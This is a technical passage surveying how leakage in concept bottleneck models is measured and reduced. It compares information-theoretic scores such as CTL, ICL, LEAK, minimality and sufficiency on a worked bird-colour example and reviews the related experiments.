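The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of unit $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $y$ is the task label. Dividing by the entropy of $y$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. For the interconcept leakage score (ICL), they first normalise the information that two variables $u$ and $v$ share:

$$N(u,v)=\frac{I(u;v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}}.$$

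The score of units $i$ and $j$ then compares the two units with their two labels:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\big).$$

A model's CTL is the average over its units, and its ICL is the average over all pairs.

Each formula subtracts the value for the labels themselves, so a faithful detector scores 0 however strongly the concepts are correlated. Parisini and colleagues attribute a negative difference to poor concept learning and set the score to zero. A deficit in one unit therefore can't cancel a surplus in another, and random mistakes, which raise OIS, don't raise either of these scores.

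ICL compares the units with each other, not with the labels, so a model with its wing and tail units swapped gets an ICL of 0. ICL can also be positive when neither unit carries any extra information about the other's concept. Suppose both units of an otherwise faithful detector encode in their spare decimals whether the bird faces left, which half the birds do regardless of their colours. The units then share 1.278 bits out of 2, and ICL is $0.639-0.278=0.361$.

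Averaging also hides isolated faults. With 112 concepts, a single pair of units with an ICL of 0.722 adds about 0.0001 to the overall score. Parisini and colleagues also report scores for each concept, which show that leakage can be uneven. In one comparison of two dSprites models, the units for one concept leaked about equally in both models, while those for other concepts differed clearly.

### The four detectors

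CTL depends on the task, so the table gives it for three possible questions about the bird. These are exact values, before any estimation.

| Detector | ICL | CTL: are the wings black? | CTL: is the tail black? | CTL: are both black? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden-copy | 0.722 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.372 |
| Substitute | 0.722 | 0.361 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

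Each unit of the hidden-copy detector determines both concepts, so each has 1.722 bits of entropy and shares all of it with the other unit. The substitute's two units are identical, so they share their single bit. In both cases the normalised information is 1, and subtracting 0.278 for the labels leaves an ICL of 0.722. If only the wing unit were a hidden copy and the tail unit faithful, ICL would be 0.484.

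CTL sometimes separates these two detectors. When the question is whether both parts are black, either label alone supplies 63% of the information in the answer, while one hidden-copy unit supplies all of it. The substitute's tail unit supplies 63%, as the tail label does, but it gets this information from the wings. When the question is about the tail, the substitute's tail unit has lost most of the relevant information, but the formula converts this loss to zero.

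The biased detector gets a perfect score in every column, although its wing unit fails four times as often on birds whose wings and tail differ (20%) as on birds whose wings and tail match (5%). Differing birds make up a fifth of the images, so each kind of mistake affects 4% of all images. Mistakes on differing birds make the wing unit agree with the tail label, while mistakes on matching birds make it disagree. The two effects cancel, so the units agree in 80% of images, as the labels do.

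A stronger bias would raise ICL. If the wing unit were always right on matching birds but wrong on half of the others, it would be 90% accurate and agree with the tail unit in 90% of images, giving an ICL of 0.253.

Like OIS, ICL shrinks as the labels become more correlated. The substitute scores 1 when the labels are independent, 0.286 when they agree in 95% of images, and 0.141 when they agree in 98%.

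### Estimating the information

Parisini and colleagues replace bins with a nearest-neighbour estimator that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. It treats each example as a point whose coordinates are the values of the two variables, and finds the distance from that point to its third-nearest neighbour. It then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each axis separately. If the variables are strongly related, examples that are close on one axis are usually close on the other, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. Because the distance adapts to how tightly the examples cluster, the estimator can distinguish narrow bands of values, like the hidden-copy detector's, that a wide bin would merge, provided each band contains enough examples.

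The entropies in the ICL formula are harder to determine. A discrete variable's entropy equals its information about itself. A continuous activation has infinite information about itself in theory, so any finite estimate depends on the estimator and the sample. For example, the nearest-neighbour formula gives 8.6 bits of self-information for any 1,000 distinct activations, however they are distributed, while a binary label has at most 1 bit. Using this figure in the denominator would give soft units a much lower ICL than hard units with the same amount of shared information. CTL avoids the problem when the task label is a class, because it divides only by the entropy of that label.

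### Comparison with the damage from interventions

To validate the scores, Parisini and colleagues compare them with the accuracy a model loses when someone corrects all of its concepts. Their intervention score is

$$S_{\mathrm{int}}=a_{\mathrm{ref}}-a_{\mathrm{int}},$$

where $a_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the task accuracy after every correction. The reference $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the accuracy of a new label predictor of the same type, trained on the true concept labels. A label predictor that relies on leaked information does badly when it receives clean values, which raises $S_{\mathrm{int}}$. Using a reference avoids blaming leakage for errors that this type of predictor would make anyway.

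The first test used the three matched pairs on which OIS gave no clear answer.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | $S_{\mathrm{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | soft, $\lambda=5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| TabularToy | logit, $\lambda=5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logit, $\lambda=5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| dSprites | logit, $\lambda=0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
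| 3dshapes | soft, $\lambda=0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3dshapes | soft, $\lambda=0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

Parisini and colleagues judge that one model leaks more than another if its CTL and ICL are both higher with high statistical confidence, or if one is higher and the other is compatible with no difference. If the scores clearly point in opposite directions, the rule does not rank the models. In all three pairs, the rule selected the model with the higher $S_{\mathrm{int}}$.

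The second test measured the correlation between each score and $S_{\mathrm{int}}$ across soft and logit CBMs trained with different values of $\lambda$.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, correlation 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, correlation 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly dependent concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
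| 3dshapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly dependent concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL beat OIS on all six datasets, but ICL beat it on only three. Every score was less strongly related to $S_{\mathrm{int}}$ when the concepts were strongly dependent, which is when a CBM developer is most likely to need such a score. This may be partly because ICL and OIS have a smaller range under strong correlation.

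These figures are imprecise. The value of 0.54 for CTL has a p-value of 0.059, which is about what a dozen independent models would give. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.05 to 0.85, so the drop from 0.75 could be chance. However, all nine comparisons between weakly and strongly dependent concepts go in the same direction.

The models in each comparison also covered a thousandfold range of $\lambda$. Weak concept supervision raises both leakage and the damage from interventions, so even a crude leakage score would show some correlation with that damage over such a range. The matched pairs are better evidence that the scores can help in choosing between two similar models, although there are only three pairs.

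### Whether hard models can leak

Parisini and colleagues also tested the scores on hard, independently trained CBMs, which they assume cannot leak. Neither CTL nor ICL differed significantly from zero on any dataset, regardless of how dependent the concepts were on each other.

That assumption conflicts with the score it is supposed to validate, because the substitute detector is hard and has an ICL of 0.722. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) takes a more moderate view, citing Mahinpei and colleagues for the claim that hard units leak too, though less than soft ones.

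The near-zero results still suggest that these encoders didn't rely much on substitutes, but the test is easy to pass if the units are accurate. A binary unit that matches its label in almost every image has almost the same mutual information with any other variable as the label does, so any score that subtracts a label baseline will be close to zero. A more demanding test would use concepts so strongly correlated, and so difficult to see, that binary units often learn the wrong one.

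### Four causes of leakage

After validating the scores, Parisini and colleagues used them to find which design choices increase leakage. The first cause is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero, at a level that depended on the type of model. Raising $\lambda$ above about 10 could lower task accuracy or increase leakage. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs reached a task accuracy above 90% at each of $\lambda = 10$, 20 and 50, and on 3dshapes the leakage of soft models rose again to well above its minimum.

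The second cause of leakage is that a unit can carry more information than its label. A binary label needs only two values, but a logit unit can take any value. Logit units had a higher minimum leakage than soft units on every dataset, and raising $\lambda$ reduced their leakage less.

The third cause of leakage is an incomplete concept set. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from each dataset, for example keeping only 22 of the 112 in CUB. A label predictor trained on the remaining true labels then reached 83.6% accuracy on CUB and 65.5% on 3dshapes, compared with 100% before. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and $\lambda$. At low $\lambda$, the models kept almost the same task accuracy as with the full concept set, so the units must have supplied the missing information.

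The fourth cause of leakage is a label predictor too simple for the task. When Parisini and colleagues gave soft CBMs a linear label predictor and added nonlinear terms to three tasks, leakage increased in seven of nine combinations.

The new TabularToy task doesn't seem to fit the explanation. Its answer is "yes" if $c_1+c_2+c_3-c_1c_2\geq 2$, which means that concept 3 is present along with at least one of the others. A linear predictor can represent this exactly by checking whether $c_1+c_2+2c_3$ exceeds 2.5, yet Parisini and colleagues report that their linear predictor reached only 68.7% on the true labels. Either they used a different formula or the predictor failed to learn an easy rule, so the other two datasets are better evidence for the explanation.

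Correlation between the labels is not one of the four causes. Parisini and colleagues also mention that an encoder may be unable to learn the concepts and the relations between them, but they exclude this problem from their experiments by choosing encoders that are good enough. Substitution is most likely when an encoder struggles to detect one of two correlated concepts, so these experiments provide little evidence about it.

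### Why vector units lose the label baseline

CTL and ICL don't carry over to the vectors of a concept embedding model. The error in an estimate of mutual information depends on how many numbers the variable contains. Subtracting the information in a single binary label from the information in a 16-number vector would therefore mix leakage with a difference in estimation error. Parisini and colleagues instead report normalised information without a baseline and compare concept embedding models only with one another. For other concepts, they use

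$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j<i}\frac{I(\hat c_i;c_j)}{H(c_j)},$$

where $\hat c_i$ is now the vector that unit $i$ passes on. They use similar averages for the task label and for each unit's own concept.

Without a baseline, the measure again assumes that the concepts are independent. In the bird example, a faithful detector scores 0.278 bits, and a less accurate one scores lower. If each unit were right in a random 80% of images, for instance, it would carry only 0.096 bits about the other concept.

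This matters for one of their main findings, that stronger concept supervision makes the vectors more informative about other concepts as well as their own. They count the increase as interconcept leakage, but some increase is unavoidable when concepts are correlated and the units become more accurate. Greater accuracy can't explain an increase between independent concepts, so there it does indicate leakage.

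When Parisini and colleagues applied CTL and ICL to the probabilities that a concept embedding model also computes, both scores fell as supervision increased. Meanwhile, the vectors that the label predictor uses contained more information about other concepts, so someone who checked only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that leakage was disappearing.

Parisini and colleagues also found a form of leakage specific to models trained with interventions, which they call alignment leakage. An intervention selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the truth, so the network can improve its results after interventions by putting more information about the task into the matching vector than into the other. They measured alignment leakage as the difference in task information between matching and non-matching vectors, and found it on TabularToy and CUB but not on dSprites, 3dshapes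 or HAM10K.

### Information that the whole concept set lacks

CTL compares each unit with its own label, one unit at a time. Makonnen and colleagues instead compare all the units with all the labels at once:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c).$$

Leakage, on this definition, is the information that the concept activations add about the task label once every concept label is known. Conditioning on all the concept labels accounts for any correlation between them.

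Considering all the units together can reveal leakage that CTL misses. Suppose the task is to tell young birds from adults, half the birds are young, and age is unrelated to the two colours. Unit 1 records the wings and, in its later decimal places, whether the bird faces left. Unit 2 records the tail and whether exactly one of "faces left" and "young" is true. Neither unit alone carries any information about age, so CTL is 0, and ICL is 0 as well. Together the units determine age exactly, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives 1 bit.

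However, the measure cannot exceed $H(y\mid c)$, which is zero if the concept labels determine the answer. It is therefore 0 for all four detectors on all three questions in the earlier table, including the hidden-copy detector. It would also be 0 for the 3dshapes model that lost 67 percentage points after interventions, because the concepts in that dataset determine the class. The measure captures information that the concept set lacks, and cannot show that one concept's unit contains information about another listed concept.

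To estimate the two entropies, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the labels and another to predict it from the labels and activations together. They then adjust the predicted probabilities to match how often each classifier is right, because overconfident predictions would distort the log loss. They use each classifier's average log loss as its entropy estimate.

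The measure was tested on artificial data with an adjustable amount of leakage. Some input features determined the concepts, while others affected only the activations and the answer. Assigning more features to the concepts left fewer to leak, and the estimates fell as expected in nearly every setting. The tests used 500 to 10,000 examples and 50 to 200 concepts. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most stable estimates, while random forests often gave negative ones.

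The difference between two estimated losses can be negative, although true mutual information can't. If the second classifier makes poor use of its extra inputs, its loss rises and the measure understates the leakage. If the first classifier is the weaker one, the measure shows leakage that doesn't exist. Makonnen and colleagues also trained soft CBMs on artificial data and found that the estimate fell as $\lambda$ rose, but they did not test the measure on real images.

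### Adding concepts from the least relevant

Another way to look for leakage is to see whether units for irrelevant concepts predict the answer. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, turn this idea into a score called LEAK. They rank the concepts by the correlation between their true labels and the answer, starting with the weakest. For each number $\ell$ from 1 to $K$, they train two linear classifiers to predict the answer from the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the true labels and one using the activations. They compare the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true cases found:

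$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ F_1^{\hat c}(\ell)-F_1^{c}(\ell)\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\big(1-F_1^{c}(\ell)\big)}.$$

The denominator is the largest total gap possible, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

When the task is to predict whether the wings are black, the tail concept comes first. The tail label predicts black wings with an F1 of 0.8, while the substitute's tail unit, which actually detects wings, reaches 1. With both concepts, the labels and the units each reach 1. The substitute therefore has a LEAK of $0.2/0.2=1$, the highest possible. When the task is to predict the tail concept, the substitute's LEAK is 0.

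A linear classifier can place only one threshold on a single hidden-copy unit. The best threshold gives an F1 of 0.909 and a LEAK of 0.55, but a threshold in the middle of the range gives an F1 of 0.8 and a LEAK of 0. The LEAK score therefore depends partly on how the threshold is set.

Unlike ICL, LEAK doesn't shrink as correlation rises. The substitute still scores 1 on the wing question when the labels agree in 98% of images, but the denominator is then only 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in a single F1 value could change LEAK by as much as 0.5.

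Debole and colleagues used the score to compare an ordinary CBM with models that learn concepts from labels generated by vision-language models. The ordinary CBM scored 0.18 on 3dshapes, 0.41 on CelebA and 0.10 on CUB. A model trained on labels from Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions, scored 0.92 on CelebA but only 0.06 on 3dshapes. The low score isn't reassuring, because the model's answers on 3dshapes were close to random. Its units evidently contained too little information about the task to leak much.

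All the models trained on generated labels scored 0.02 or less on CUB. This probably has more to do with the dataset than with the models. The 112 true labels identify the species perfectly, and Parisini and colleagues' set of 22 already identifies it 83.6% of the time. A few dozen labels therefore leave almost no room for activations to improve on them.

### Routes that bypass the units

All of these scores measure the concept units, so a low score is of little use for judging a model whose label predictor has other inputs, such as the energy-based concept bottleneck model in Skirzyński and colleagues' synthetic benchmark. That model detects the concepts from an encoding of the image and, until someone intervenes, predicts the answer from the same encoding. Its units could match the concept labels exactly, giving a CTL and an ICL of 0, while its answers depended on something else in the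 image.

The effect can be large in the benchmark, where the task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. In the version with concept labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the energy-based model was right 83.8% of the time without interventions, but only 66.2% of the time after corrections to at most one concept per robot. Accuracy after the corrections was the same whether they came from ground-truth labels, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time, or a language model. The content of the corrections evidently mattered very little, so most of the loss probably came from the model no longer predicting directly from the image.

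Makonnen and colleagues' formula could cover such a route, because one can replace the concept activations with any internal representation, including the image encoding. Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler test that doesn't require estimating information. They intervened with the model's own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change any yes-or-no prediction, so a model that used only those predictions would keep its accuracy. On the concept sets that software had chosen or labelled, accuracy fell by about as much as after corrections with ground-truth labels.

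In the bird example, this test would expose a label predictor that relied on the hidden-copy detector's spare decimals, because rounding removes them. It would not expose the substitute detector, whose units already output only 0 or 1.

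## Minimality, sufficiency and factorised support: definitions that allow dependent concepts

ICL gives the biased detector a perfect score because it compares total amounts of shared information, in which the wing unit's two kinds of mistake cancel. Comparing only birds with the same wings avoids this cancellation. Among birds with black wings, a pure wing unit should behave the same way whatever the tail looks like. The requirement then changes from $I(\hat c_i;c_j)=0$, which rules out accurate units when concepts are correlated, to

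$$I(\hat c_i;c_j\mid c_i)=0.$$

The left side is the number of bits that unit $i$ adds about concept $j$ for someone who already knows concept $i$.

A faithful unit equals its label, so it adds 0 bits of information about the other concept. The wing label leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the tail. The hidden-copy detector's wing unit removes all of that uncertainty, so it adds 0.722 bits. The substitute's tail unit adds the same amount about the wings.

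The biased detector no longer gets a perfect score. Among black-winged birds, its wing unit outputs 1 for 95% of those with a black tail and 80% of those with a pale one, or 92% overall. The entropy of this output is 0.402 bits, which falls to 0.374 once the tail is known. The unit therefore adds 0.029 bits of information about the tail, calculated from the unrounded entropies.

An identity shows why comparing totals misses this:

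$$I(\hat c_i;c_j)-I(c_i;c_j)=I(\hat c_i;c_j\mid c_i)-I(c_i;c_j\mid \hat c_i).$$

The left side is the unit's total minus the label's. The right side is what the unit adds to the label (the surplus) minus what the label adds to the unit (the deficit). For the biased detector, both terms on the right are 0.029, so the difference is zero. Any inaccurate unit can have a deficit, and it can hide a real surplus.

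The conditional measure still shrinks as the correlation grows. At 98% agreement, the hidden-copy unit adds only 0.141 bits, because that is all the uncertainty about the tail label that remains once the wing label is known. Dividing by $H(c_j\mid c_i)$, the most that any unit could add, would correct for this. The hidden-copy and substitute units would then score 1 unless the correlation is perfect, and the biased unit would score 0.04 at 80% agreement. However, at 98% agreement the score would depend on the 2% of images where wings and tail differ.

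### Four properties and two theorems

Almudévar and Ortega build a full definition of disentanglement from conditional statements like this one. They divide the content of an image into the factors that matter for the task and nuisances that don't, such as shadows. In the notation used for CBMs, they want four things from the unit for concept $i$:

- Factors-invariance, $I(\hat c_i;c_{-i}\mid c_i)=0$, where $c_{-i}$ stands for all the other concepts. Once concept $i$ is known, the unit adds nothing about the others.
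- Nuisances-invariance, $I(\hat c_i;n\mid c_i)=0$. The unit adds nothing about the nuisances $n$ either.
- Representations-invariance, $I(c_i;\hat c_{-i}\mid\hat c_i)=0$. The other units add nothing about concept $i$ to what unit $i$ already provides.
- Explicitness, $I(c_i;x\mid\hat c)=0$. The image adds nothing about concept $i$ once all the activations are known.

Factors-invariance is the conditional counterpart of modularity, and representations-invariance is the counterpart of completeness in DCI. Like a DCI score, representations-invariance can drop merely because a unit makes random mistakes.

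The two theorems reduce these four properties to two. A unit is minimal if it contains information only about its own concept, that is, if $I(\hat c_i;x\mid c_i)=0$. It is sufficient if it contains all the information the image contains about that concept, that is, if $I(c_i;x\mid\hat c_i)=0$.

The first theorem is that a minimal unit is both factors-invariant and nuisances-invariant. A unit gets all its information from the image, so it cannot contain more information about all the concepts together than about the image. If the unit is minimal, its information about the image equals its information about concept $i$. It therefore contains no additional information about the other concepts, and the same argument applies to the nuisances.

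By the second theorem, a unit is sufficient if and only if it is representations-invariant and the whole set of units is explicit for that unit's concept.

Almudévar and Ortega describe a representation as disentangled, in the sense of the four properties, "if and only if" it is minimal and sufficient. Their first theorem doesn't support this, because its converse is false. Suppose there is a third concept, a hooked beak, which half the birds have regardless of their colours or which way they face. A wing unit could record in its spare decimals whether exactly one of "hooked beak" and "faces left" is true. This reveals nothing about either the beak or the direction on its own, so the unit is invariant to the other concepts and to the nuisance. But the unit isn't minimal, because it carries a bit that has nothing to do with wings.

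Minimality is therefore the stricter requirement, which is an advantage for a CBM. It also requires no nuisance labels, which hardly any dataset has.

### Turning the definitions into scores

Almudévar and Ortega measure both properties as fractions:

$$m_i=\frac{I(\hat c_i;c_i)}{I(\hat c_i;x)},\qquad s_i=\frac{I(\hat c_i;c_i)}{I(c_i;x)}.$$

Minimality $m_i$ is the share of the unit's information that concerns its concept. Sufficiency $s_i$ is the share of the available information about the concept that the unit holds. To estimate both, the activations are sorted into 20 bins. The binned activation is treated as a function of the image, so $I(\hat c_i;x)$ is its entropy. The image is also assumed to determine the concept, so $I(c_i;x)$ is the concept's entropy.

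For the bird example, averaging over the two units gives these values:

| Detector | Bits added about the other concept (unit 1, unit 2) | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden-copy | 0.722, 0.722 | 0.581 | 1 |
| Substitute | 0, 0.722 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Biased | 0.029, 0 | 0.799 | 0.799 |

The table uses the known pairing of units and concepts. The original formulas instead match each unit with the concept it fits best. This raises the substitute's minimality to 1, because both its units detect wings perfectly.

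The biased detector loses far more minimality than its 0.029 bits account for. Its wing unit has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.598 bits concern the wings. The other 0.402 count as foreign information, because the network always gives the same output for the same image, so its mistakes must depend on something in the image. A unit with the same accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated to tails would have the same minimality. Distinguishing a unit that depends on a correlated concept from one that is merely inaccurate therefore still requires the conditional information about each of the other concepts.

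Minimality also depends on the number of bins. If a soft unit's activations are spread evenly over 0–0.05 and 0.95–1, then 20 bins give it 1 bit of entropy and a minimality of 1. With 200 bins, its entropy rises to 4.32 bits and its minimality falls to 0.23. Almudévar and Ortega found that the number of bins made little difference in their tests, but a perfect unit in their artificial data takes only five values.

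### The experiments with dependent factors

On that artificial data, both scores reached 1 for a perfect representation at every level of dependence. This tests the estimator more than the idea, because the ratios equal 1 by definition when each unit is a relabelled copy of its factor. When random noise was added to the units while the factors were kept independent, minimality fell as the noise grew, and none of the other scores changed.

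For a harder test, they trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and 3dshapes, combining six architectures with six training losses. They then correlated one, two or three pairs of factors, or one factor with all the others, and checked whether each score ranked the encoders in the same order as two measures of usefulness.

One measure was how accurately a random forest trained on 1,000 examples could predict a factor from a single component. When the factors were independent, sufficiency had the strongest rank correlation with this accuracy, and most of the other scores also correlated reasonably well. As dependence increased, sufficiency kept its correlation, but the correlations of the other scores, including MIG, SAP and DCI, dropped sharply. This isn't very surprising, since sufficiency measures how much a single component reveals about a factor, which is nearly what the random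 forest's accuracy measures.

The other measure was the interventional robustness score, which is 1 if a component changes only when its own factor changes. Minimality correlated strongly and positively with it on every dataset and at every level of dependence. Most other scores had weak or negative correlations with it, even when the factors were independent. This is better evidence because the robustness score, unlike minimality, involves changing one factor while holding the others fixed. However, none of the encoders was a CBM.

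### How many images conditioning needs

A wing unit that adds information about tails may be responding to belly colour, which tends to match tail colour, rather than to the tail itself. Testing this requires comparing birds with the same wings and belly, while also holding fixed every other concept correlated with the tail. Fixing the wings and ten more binary concepts divides the images into as many as 2,048 groups, and CUB has only 5,794 test images. CUB also assigns concept labels by species, so fixing enough of the other concepts often fixes the tail label too, leaving no variation in it to measure.

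Conditioning on even one concept can be a problem when the effect is small. Estimates of information from counts are too high on average, because random differences between groups look like dependence. For a binary concept and a unit whose activations fill 20 bins, the usual approximation puts this error at about 0.027 bits with 1,000 images, nearly as large as the biased detector's 0.029 bits. The error would be about 0.001 bits for a hard unit, which has only two possible outputs.

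Minimality doesn't require these groups, because it uses only the unit's entropy and the labels of the unit's own concept. But like MIG, it relies on bins, so it is hard to apply to vector units.

### When the image does not settle the concept

Both definitions work well as long as every image shows whether the concept is present. If some images don't, no unit can be both minimal and sufficient, unless no image gives any information about the concept.

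An exactly minimal unit depends on the image only through the true value of its concept. If the concept is tail colour, the unit's output must have one distribution for every photograph of a black-tailed bird and one for every photograph of a pale-tailed bird. But suppose that some photographs, however rare, leave the tail out of view and could show either kind of bird. The output is computed from the photograph alone, so for these photographs it must match both distributions. The two distributions are therefore identical, and the unit carries no information about tail colour.

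The scores are less drastic, because they measure how close a unit comes to each ideal. In the earlier example, the tail is out of view in a random 10% of photographs and the wings are always visible. Three reasonable tail units then compare as follows, with sufficiency measured against what the image actually reveals:

| Tail unit's output when the tail is hidden | Minimality | Sufficiency | Bits added about the wings |
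|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the wings | 0.632 | 1 | 0.072 |
| the same, rounded to 1 or 0 | 0.859 | 0.925 | 0.048 |
| always 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0 |

The calibrated unit, in the top row, gives the correct probability for every photograph, and it has the lowest minimality of the three. Its activation reveals whether the tail was visible, which accounts for 0.469 bits of foreign information, and when the tail is hidden it also reveals the wings. Blurring the tail would have the same effect as hiding it. Rounding the output improves minimality, but it removes the model's uncertainty about the tail, which a user might well want to know. The unit that always outputs 0.5 is the only one that adds no information about the wings, although its minimality is barely higher than the calibrated unit's.

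A low minimality score can therefore mean that a unit's output correctly reflects uncertainty. If we still assume that the image determines the concept, the calibrated unit's sufficiency score is also 0.928 instead of 1, because the unit is penalised for lacking information about tails that are not visible.

### Training for minimality

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn minimality into a training objective. They argue that the concept loss makes each unit predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding the rest of the image. Their minimal CBM adds a third term to the usual loss:

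$$L_Y+\beta\sum_i L_{C,i}+\gamma\sum_i\big(\hat c_i(x)-t(c_i)\big)^2,$$

where $t(c_i)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

The term comes from an upper bound on $I(\hat c_i;x\mid c_i)$. If the concept label alone predicts the activation, the activation contains little other information. Almudévar and colleagues measure the distance between the unit's distribution and one that depends only on the concept label. With normal distributions of equal, fixed variance, this distance reduces to the squared error. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the activations, so the label predictor can hardly use a difference between 2.9 and 3.1. An encoding like the hidden-copy detector's should therefore be of little use.

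To test for leakage, they withheld some properties from the concept set and estimated how much the activations add about them once the concept labels are known, using a pair of classifiers much as Makonnen and colleagues do. Their leakage score is this amount as a share of the property's entropy. For properties relevant to the task, the results were:

| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary CBM | Leakage: weak, strong penalty | Task accuracy: ordinary CBM | Task accuracy: weak, strong penalty |
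|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7%, 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7%, 24.9% |
| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 2.5%, 0.0% | 100% | 100%, 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0%, 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4%, 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4%, 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3%, 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0%, 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6%, 88.7% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and AwA2 contains photographs of 50 animal species. Concept accuracy hardly changed; on CUB it was 96.3% for the ordinary model and 95.8% with the strong penalty. The loss of task accuracy is mostly intended, since the concept sets were deliberately incomplete and the ordinary models had relied on leaked information to make up for the missing concepts.

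The penalty also removed information irrelevant to the task, such as the object's orientation in 3dshapes. The activations of an ordinary CBM reduced uncertainty about orientation by 20.6%, but with the penalty, the reduction was zero even at the weak setting.

One of the low leakage figures is misleading. On 3dshapes, the task was to name the object's shape, and the withheld properties were the floor and wall colours. Two other models, which pass on binary concept values, reached only 29.7% accuracy, so the shape is hard to predict from the concepts alone. The minimal CBM with a weak penalty reached 100%, despite a leakage score of 2.5%. Its units must have encoded the shape in some form, but the leakage score barely reflected this because it measured only information about the floor and wall colours.

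The penalty achieved much less on photographs. The change on CUB was within the reported margins of error, and leakage on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that complete removal may need more capable encoders for such varied images. Ambiguous concepts may be another reason, as concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 85%. When a concept can't be determined from the image, the activation with the lowest squared error is the average of the two targets, weighted by their probabilities. For a hidden tail, this average is 1.8 if the wings are black and −1.8 if they are pale. Wing colour can therefore still be inferred from the tail activation in those photographs even if the penalty is perfectly optimised, limited only by the added noise.

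These experiments also provide some support for OIS. Across the models compared, its rank correlation with leakage was between 0.81 and 0.90 on four datasets and 0.66 on AwA2. DCI disentanglement was less strongly related to leakage on every dataset except AwA2.

### Penalising all the information in the units

Galliamov and colleagues also use an information penalty, but theirs covers everything the activations contain about the image, without conditioning on the labels. For a single unit, that total has two parts:

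$$I(\hat c_i;x)=I(\hat c_i;c_i)+I(\hat c_i;x\mid c_i).$$

The penalty therefore also applies to the information the unit should carry about its concept, so the concept loss has to keep that information in the unit.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total information that the concepts contain about the image, but this total is a poor guide to purity when concepts are correlated. In the bird example, the two units together contain 1.722 bits about the image in the faithful, hidden-copy and biased detectors, so the penalty is the same for all three. The substitute's two identical units contain only 1 bit, so the penalty by itself would favour the substitute.

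The penalty has two versions, one based on a bound and one on a direct estimate. On CUB, species accuracy for a soft, jointly trained CBM rose from 70.8% to about 72.7% with either version, and concept accuracy stayed near 96%. A hard, independently trained model improved from 64.4% to about 69%. On aPY, a set of everyday photographs in 32 classes, the soft joint model rose from 79.7% to 85.0% with one version and 86.0% with the other. Results on AwA2 were mixed, with changes of about a point in either direction.

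It isn't clear that compression caused these gains. Galliamov and colleagues measured the information in the soft joint model and found that the penalised versions contained more about the image than the ordinary one. They argue that ordinary CBMs compress too much and discard useful features. Changing the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 also made almost no difference, with CUB accuracy staying between 72.2% and 72.9%. Unlike the ordinary models, the penalised ones also add random noise to the concept activations. A model with the noise but a penalty weight of zero would show which change mattered, but they did not test a weight of zero.

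The leakage results on AwA2 and aPY, which show lower OIS with the penalty for every model, also need checking. The AwA2 table has exactly the same figures as the CUB table for two unpenalised models, including the margins. Every average in the aPY table is within 0.1 points of the corresponding AwA2 average, although the datasets have different images and the margins are often above 1 point. Until someone explains these similarities, the two tables shouldn't count as separate confirmations of the CUB result.

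### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Another way to relax independence is to require only that every combination of factor values can occur, regardless of how often. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, give the example of cows and camels. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are correlated, but a cow on sand is still possible.

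The support of a set of units is the set of activation combinations that occur at all. It factorises if every value of one unit occurs with every value of the others. With $S$ as the actual support and $S^\times$ as the set of all combinations of the individual values, Roth and colleagues measure the gap by the Hausdorff distance:

$$d_H(S,S^\times)=\sup_{z\in S^\times}\ \inf_{z'\in S}\ d(z,z').$$

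The distance is the largest gap between a possible combination and the nearest combination that actually occurs. It is zero if every possible combination occurs.

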